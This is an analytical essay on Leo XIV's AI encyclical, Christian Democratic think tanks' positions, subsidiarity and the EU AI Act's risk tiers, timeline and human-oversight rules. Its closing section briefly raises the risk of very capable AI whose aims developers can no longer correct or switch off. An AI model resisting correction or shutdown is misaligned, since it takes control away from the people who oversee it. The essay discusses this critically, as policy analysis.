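A property regime for the digital age would change who decides about data. Leo XIV argues in paragraph 108 that private owners alone should not control data, because many people contribute to it, and he suggests managing it as a shared good. If a company trains a diagnostic system on a hospital's scans, patients might get a say in how the company uses them, and a university or a smaller competitor might get access on public terms. This would weaken the company's advantage, but it would also give more people access to sensitive data,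 and calling the data a common good doesn't settle who may see it.

Leo XIV's most concrete proposal on the dignity of work, in paragraph 156, is that companies accompany every introduction of AI with verifiable measures on jobs, retraining and participation. An insurer that automates its claims department would have to show what happens to the staff before it switches the system on. German works councils already have a say over technology that can monitor employees, so lawmakers could extend that right. The hard case is an insurer whose competitors automate first. Paragraph 152 rules out systematically sacrificing jobs for higher profits, but this insurer may be cutting jobs to survive.

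Schauf is closest to the Freiburg School when he calls for a policy against concentrated digital power. Competition authorities could block mergers between AI developers and suppliers of computing power, or make dominant platforms work with rival services. Leo XIV wants to free technology from monopolistic control (paragraph 110) but does not specify which policy instruments to use.

Schauf regards the information order as a new social issue. The phrase recalls the "social question" of the nineteenth century, the misery of industrial workers to which Leo XIII responded in *Rerum Novarum*. Treating the information order this way could mean that platforms disclose how they select content and that public money supports journalism. Given the Pope's distrust of centralised control, a state that funds reporters must not also tell them what is true.

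Schauf deliberately leaves the geopolitics of digital sovereignty to a separate agenda. This is a large omission, because many of the companies he has in mind are based in the United States, whose government may well object to foreign rules for them.

### Can subsidiarity justify rules above the nation state?

Under subsidiarity, a task belongs to a larger body if only that body can do it. The principle can therefore support rules from Brussels or the United Nations, although Christian Democrats usually cite it to keep power local. A town can't make a global platform explain its ranking, and a small country may not manage it either, because the company can threaten to leave. The EU treaties contain much the same test. Outside its exclusive powers, the Union may act only where member states cannot sufficiently achieve an aim and the Union can achieve it better.

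Paragraph 71 strengthens the case. If the company already stands at the top, a European rule that forces it to hear appeals moves power down, even though the rule comes from far above the town. The objection that a company is not a level of government and that its users can go elsewhere holds where people have a real alternative, and there subsidiarity gives little reason to regulate from above. But the newspaper would lose its readers if it left the platform.

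Supporters of supranational rules still have to show, for each task, that smaller units can't do it. Germany gave its own cartel office special powers over large digital companies in 2021, so a big state can handle some of these tasks alone. Even where only the EU can impose a duty, it need not make every decision that follows. It could require platforms to hear appeals while national bodies rule on them and schools choose whether to use AI. Leo XIV seems to want a division like this. In paragraph 109 he objects to limiting communities to oversight after others have set the standards, an objection that applies to standards from Brussels as well as California. In paragraph 153 he looks to national and local solutions for job losses.

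Kirchschläger proposes global AI regulation based on human rights and a UN agency to enforce it. The University of Lucerne's *Analysis of Leo XIV's Encyclical "Magnifica Humanitas"* presents the encyclical as continued papal support for both proposals. Leo XIV does want stronger international institutions, but he names no such agency in paragraphs 64 and 226, and he thinks the UN needs profound reform. Under the principle of subsidiarity, a UN agency should get only the tasks that the EU and other regional bodies can't handle.

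### Two readings from the Martens Centre

The Wilfried Martens Centre, the think tank of the European People's Party, to which the CDU belongs, has published two very different readings of the encyclical. *Subsidiarity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is about human agency. Powerful AI requires concentrated money, data and computing capacity, and people may be tempted to let it judge for them. Platforms also deal with each user directly and so bypass the families, schools, churches and local media in which people learn to judge and take part. The Martens Centre wants to strengthen these institutions against both an overcentralised state and an overconcentrated market. This is a useful addition to Schauf, because no legal framework can keep a local newspaper open if too few people want to read it, even if the paper wins every appeal against the platform.

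Reho (2026), in *Between Babel and Power Politics*, writes about international order and says little about AI. He reads the Tower of Babel, the Pope's image for projects built on pride and uniformity, as the West's attempt after the Cold War to spread liberal democracy and market capitalism everywhere. This reading goes beyond the encyclical, where the "technocratic paradigm" (paragraph 92) means letting efficiency, control and profit alone decide. Still, it is a fair warning against a single set of AI rules for the whole world.

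Reho also adopts the Pope's phrase "healthy realism" and concludes that Europe needs the means to defend itself, ideally in common. He can cite paragraph 218, where Leo XIV says that realism does not reduce politics to morality. But the Pope deplores the change in attitudes to rearmament in paragraph 190, and in paragraph 192 he calls just war theory outdated, while keeping a strict right to self-defence. A common European defence is compatible with that right, but the Pope hardly recommends one. Subsidiarity may be a better argument for it, since parishes can't defend a border. It also fits the other reading, because parishes can teach people to take part in public life.

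### Too many rules, or too little detail?

In *Markets, mercy, and true prudence*, Abbott shares the Pope's concern for workers and the poor but rejects his remedies. A former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition authority, he argues that heavy or vague AI rules can entrench the companies they target, because large firms can afford compliance departments and lobbyists that start-ups, universities and parishes can't. He adds that regulators have their own interests, and that rules protecting visible jobs now may prevent better ones later. Abbott thinks subsidiarity should restrain the state. He would have it punish fraud, coercion and privacy violations and otherwise rely mainly on competition.

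The concern about compliance costs is serious. Lawmakers can partly address it by tying duties to size, and the demands in paragraph 71 apply to platforms that control other people's access, which a parish does not do. Competition is a less complete answer than Abbott suggests. The Freiburg economists also trusted competition to limit power, but only if a strong state protected it.

Abbott and Leo XIV hold very similar views of subsidiarity. Both Abbott and the Pope, in paragraph 73, write that subsidiarity and solidarity each go wrong without the other. They disagree about which power is harder to escape, which can't be settled by doctrine. Someone who can choose among several AI models but lives under one government has some reason to agree with Abbott, while a newspaper that depends on a single platform has reason to agree with the Pope.

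The philosopher Norbert Paulo makes almost the opposite complaint in the Catholic University of Eichstätt-Ingolstadt's *Safeguarding the human*. He finds the encyclical too vague in key areas and distrusts its stark choice between Babel and Jerusalem, the city whose walls the people rebuilt together. Most AI projects surely resemble neither. His colleague Martin Kirschner thinks it a strength that the Pope keeps asking who controls a technology and who benefits. Another colleague, Martin Schneider, adds that this power is easy to miss because algorithms look neutral but embody interests and value judgments.

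Leo XIV anticipated the complaint that his encyclical lacks detail. He writes in paragraph 24 that Catholic social teaching is not a collection of technical solutions, and in paragraph 26 that no single response suits every country. That is a reasonable defence for a pope, who would otherwise be claiming the economic expertise that Abbott denies him, but a political foundation can't use it. Schauf offers his paper as a catalyst for turning principles into concrete regulation, so somebody at the foundation will eventually have to specify which companies the rules cover and who enforces them when a company in California refuses to comply.

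## How do these values shape its position on AI regulation?

The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung broadly supports the EU AI Act, which imposes stricter duties on riskier applications. On its AI page, it defends this position by appealing to fundamental rights, democracy and competitiveness, but does not mention the Christian image of humanity. Its principles are compatible with that image, but also with several secular outlooks, and they can conflict with each other in specific cases.

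### Five principles and two conflicts

The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung sets out five principles on its current *Artificial Intelligence* page. AI must serve humanity by supporting people and expanding what they can do. Freedom, democracy and the rule of law remain the benchmark, so decisions must stay transparent and the state's use of AI open to democratic scrutiny. Innovation and responsibility go together. Regulation must be proportionate, with clear rules that limit risks without needlessly restricting innovation and competitiveness. Finally, Europe must remain technologically capable.

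Most mainstream parties in Europe could endorse this list. The foundation is more informative where it admits that its aims can conflict. Efficiency can conflict with transparency, because the most powerful systems are often the hardest to understand. The foundation wants people to be able to trace how a system reached its result whenever the state is deciding, as in a tax assessment, or someone's rights are affected, even if that makes the process somewhat slower. It doesn't ask for full explanations everywhere, so a film recommendation, for example, can go unexplained.

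Security can also conflict with freedom, because software that uncovers fraud or detects threats early can profile people who have done nothing wrong. The foundation writes that a democracy must consciously draw a line between the two and keep reviewing it, but doesn't say where the line should be.

The foundation thinks the question is what kind of regulation AI needs, rather than how much. It regards rules as a precondition for AI's democratic legitimacy and describes the AI Act approvingly as a conscious decision based on values. It contrasts the Act with the mostly voluntary federal guidelines in the United States and with China's mix of state control and targeted support.

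### What happened to the "Christian democratic values"?

In April 2024 the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung still tied its focus on the human being to "our Christian democratic values", but the word "Christian" does not appear on the current page. "Dignity" appears only where the foundation lists its events and publications, such as the Berlin debate on the encyclical. The first principle still puts the human being at the centre but no longer gives a source for this.

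The rest of the page changed as well. In 2024 the foundation presented AI mainly as a tool for filtering data and set out no principles for regulating it. The current page includes a political programme but no longer uses the label. The foundation gives no reason for the change. It still addresses the subject, since the current page also lists Schauf's paper on the encyclical.

None of the five principles mentions subsidiarity, although it is the most specific tool Christian Democrats have for deciding who should regulate. This omission may matter more than the absence of a label. The fifth principle calls for joint European responses but does not specify which tasks a town or a member state could handle itself. Schauf, by contrast, makes subsidiarity the first of his five areas for action.

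### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. It bans practices at the highest level as unacceptable. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk uses, such as scoring exams, sorting job applications or rating credit, are legal under strict conditions. Limited-risk systems must meet transparency rules, so a chatbot's users should know they are talking to a machine. Minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters, face few or no requirements.

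Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can supervise them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions and decide not to use its output. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The law keeps a human in charge but does not address Gräb-Schmidt's question of whether a machine could ever be responsible.

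Much of this is not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act on 8 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. The main dates are now these:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models |
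| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and the start of enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that produces intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material; a duty to mark AI-generated content for systems that were on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as benefits, hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

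As of December 2026, the Act's duty of human oversight does not yet bind anyone. The foundation writes in the present tense that high-risk applications are subject to strict requirements, but these have been enacted and do not yet apply.

Lawmakers justified the delay by citing missing technical standards and unprepared national authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and that the changes are more cosmetic than real and only gave Brussels more time.

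The Omnibus relaxed the duty on companies and authorities to train their staff in AI. They now need only "support the development" of AI literacy and don't have to guarantee any particular level. Lawmakers cited the cost of compliance to justify the law's delay, but they justified its new ban on intimate images partly by the victims' human dignity.

The foundation's principle of proportion doesn't settle whether the delay was right. A small company can't sensibly prepare for standards that nobody has written, but people whose applications machines already sort must wait another year for safeguards, and some will wait much longer.

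### A benefit application

Suppose a town's housing office uses AI to prepare decisions on housing benefit. The system compares each application with income records and recommends a yes or a no, and a case handler signs the letter. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page treats such systems as high-risk even though a human makes the final decision. The same applies to software that only flags possible fraud for someone to investigate. A tool that translates the application or summarises a medical report can be exempt from the high-risk duties, provided the handler checks the material herself. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* describes the Commission's guidelines on these boundaries as a draft open to consultation, so the boundaries may still change.

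The Act justifies this strictness in terms a Christian Democrat would recognise. According to *Recital 58*, systems that decide on benefits can infringe fundamental rights, including human dignity.

The foundation's first principle, that AI should serve people, supports the project. AI can shorten the wait for the rent money and free the caseworker for difficult cases. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung lists preliminary case review among the useful applications in government and hopes that AI will reduce bureaucracy. But serving an applicant sometimes means talking to her. A woman who has just left her husband may need advice on three other benefits she didn't know about, and the form has no question about her marriage.

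The second principle requires that she can find out why the office refused her. If the town has to choose between a model that makes slightly fewer mistakes and a simpler one whose reasoning the handler can follow, it should choose the simpler one under the foundation's rule on government decisions. This means accepting a few more wrong decisions, but the applicants affected will at least be able to see the mistake and challenge it.

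The third principle requires clear responsibilities, and on paper they are clear because the handler signs. But if the office expects her to process sixty files in an eight-hour day, she has eight minutes for each and will probably follow the recommendation in nearly all of them. In *Mensch und Maschine* (2023), the Deutscher Ethikrat (German Ethics Council) sensibly proposes examining whether officials should have to justify following the machine's advice rather than departing from it. Such a requirement would make the signature meaningful, but it would also use up much of the time the software was supposed to save.

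Proportion, the fourth principle, favours the exemption for summaries and translations. But a summary can leave out the one sentence a claim depends on. The handler gains little from the summary if she reads the whole report to check for omissions. If she doesn't, the tool influences the decision almost as much as a recommendation would. The fifth principle gives the town some reason to prefer a European supplier, but that could conflict with the first if an American product worked better for applicants.

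The fraud check raises the conflict between security and freedom. Comparing an applicant's income with tax records seems reasonable. Searching her social media for signs of a hidden partner would catch some cheats too, but it would mean watching everyone who asks for help. The foundation warns against disproportionate intrusion, so its principles probably rule out the social media search, but they give little guidance on the many checks in between.

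The Omnibus, however, extends its grace period to later copies of a system if the supplier lawfully sold the first copy before 2 December 2027 and leaves the design unchanged. For systems meant for public authorities, the grace period ends on 2 August 2030. The town could therefore buy such a system in 2028 and use it for two years without the Act's high-risk duties. German social law would still protect applicants, because it already requires offices to give reasons for a written refusal and lets people object.

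AI could also help the applicant object. In a three-part series on AI and human rights (two expert interviews and an interactive web publication), the foundation argues that AI can help people assert their rights as well as raise productivity. One example would be a chatbot that explains the refusal letter and drafts a reply. Of everything the foundation proposes in its own name, this use of AI is perhaps closest to the Christian image of a free person who acts for herself. But it works only if the office gives reasons that the applicant can contest, so it depends on the second principle.

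### Would secular values lead anywhere else?

The German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat) reached very similar conclusions without appealing to religion, basing its opinion on a philosophical account of reason, action and responsibility. It holds that software cannot act or take responsibility, and that AI should support decisions without replacing the people who make them. Officials with the authority to decide must remain visible at the end of the process. For conversations with applicants, the Council rules out replacing people completely wherever the purpose requires human contact. It warns that financial help can lose its effect when an office neglects the personal side of finding out what someone needs.

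The Council is also more specific than the foundation. It uses the example of AMAS, an Austrian system that estimates jobseekers' chances of finding work. Critics said AMAS served a restrictive budget policy rather than the individual's need for help. The Council made nine recommendations for public administration, including binding quality criteria for software and effective rights to see one's file and to object. These would be more useful to a housing office than the foundation's five principles.

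The Council's secular language doesn't prove that its ideas have secular origins, because German law requires its membership to represent theological concerns alongside scientific, legal and other ones. But the language does show that people can defend the conclusions without the theology. D64 (2026), a German association for digital policy, likewise asks who is responsible when AI systems prepare or automate decisions, and starts from freedom, justice and solidarity, which the CDU and the SPD both count among their basic values.

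*Aligned in Human Dignity?* (2025), a study at the Ludovika University of Public Service in Budapest, provides evidence for a Christian contribution. It compares Pope Francis's teaching with the EU's data protection regulation, Digital Services Act and AI Act on four challenges: profiling, predictive algorithms, human intervention and manipulation. The study finds that EU law's response to each is based partly on a view of the human person that mirrors elements of Christian anthropology. For example, requiring human involvement in automated decisions reflects the view, which Francis shared, that applicants are more than their data.

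The study describes a parallel between these values and Europe's AI rules, but expressly does not claim a direct influence. Lawyers could have reached the same rules from Kant's ethics. The study's comparison with other countries is more useful here, because it finds no such approach in the United States or China, where it says efficiency and competitiveness take priority. The values may well set Europe's policy apart, but they do much less to distinguish the foundation from other Europeans, who already live under these laws whatever they believe.

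### Dignity or competitiveness?

Two of the foundation's five principles mention competitiveness, and none mentions dignity. Its recent publications show a similar emphasis. In November 2025, for the third anniversary of ChatGPT, it published an interim assessment of what lies ahead for the European economy. *The Physical Race for AI* concerns electricity, water and critical minerals as sources of leadership in AI. Dignity is the theme of the July 2026 debate on the encyclical. These titles suggest, though only weakly, that the foundation discusses dignity mainly when the Pope has raised it.

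Speakers at the foundation's AI congress, held while Lammert was still chair, took a similar view. The foundation's *Artificial intelligence as a driver of innovation in government and society* covers one discussion under the heading "Clear AI rules that do not slow Germany down". Ronja Kemmer, a CDU member of the Bundestag, argued there that Germany will gain skills only if people have freedoms and not just regulations. Lars Zimmermann, a fellow of the foundation, wanted the country to build hard skills before telling others what is ethically better or worse. These were the speakers' own views, and Zimmermann's fits awkwardly with the foundation's praise for a European approach based on values.

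Jason Chumtong, an AI expert at the foundation, tried to connect the arguments about values and competitiveness. In his contribution to Meinungsbarometer.info's *Europa will Künstliche Intelligenzen stärker regulieren*, he presents legal certainty for AI as a possible competitive advantage and asks how Europe can secure its values. The idea is attractive because a hospital may well pay more for a system it knows is lawful. But it requires rules that companies can follow in time, and companies have so far lacked that certainty because the standards are missing.

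The foundation doesn't rank its reasons for its position on regulation. Judging by its principles as a whole, it seems to treat fundamental rights as a minimum and to limit what the state requires beyond that for the sake of competitiveness. The minimum could be based on human dignity, but it could also be based on the German constitution, which the foundation's readers already accept.

### Little on losing control of advanced AI

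The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung lists six groups of risks on its AI page: disinformation, surveillance, discrimination, changes to jobs, the concentration of power in a few companies, and ethical and legal problems with autonomous systems. It does not discuss the possibility that people could lose control of a very capable AI system, for instance one whose aims its developers can no longer correct. When the foundation asks where humans must retain control, it means over decisions they might delegate to today's systems. It calls strong AI a long-term research goal and says AI is no "doomsday scenario".

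The foundation's summary of the AI Act has the same gap. It explains the four levels of risk but leaves out the separate chapter on general-purpose models, which the Act regulates by their capabilities. For the most capable of these models, the Act's recitals mention problems of control and of alignment with human intent. The foundation therefore supports a law that gives this danger more attention than its own page does. Christian Democrats have their own reason to close the gap, because people who expect to make mistakes should be wary of building anything they might not be able to switch off.
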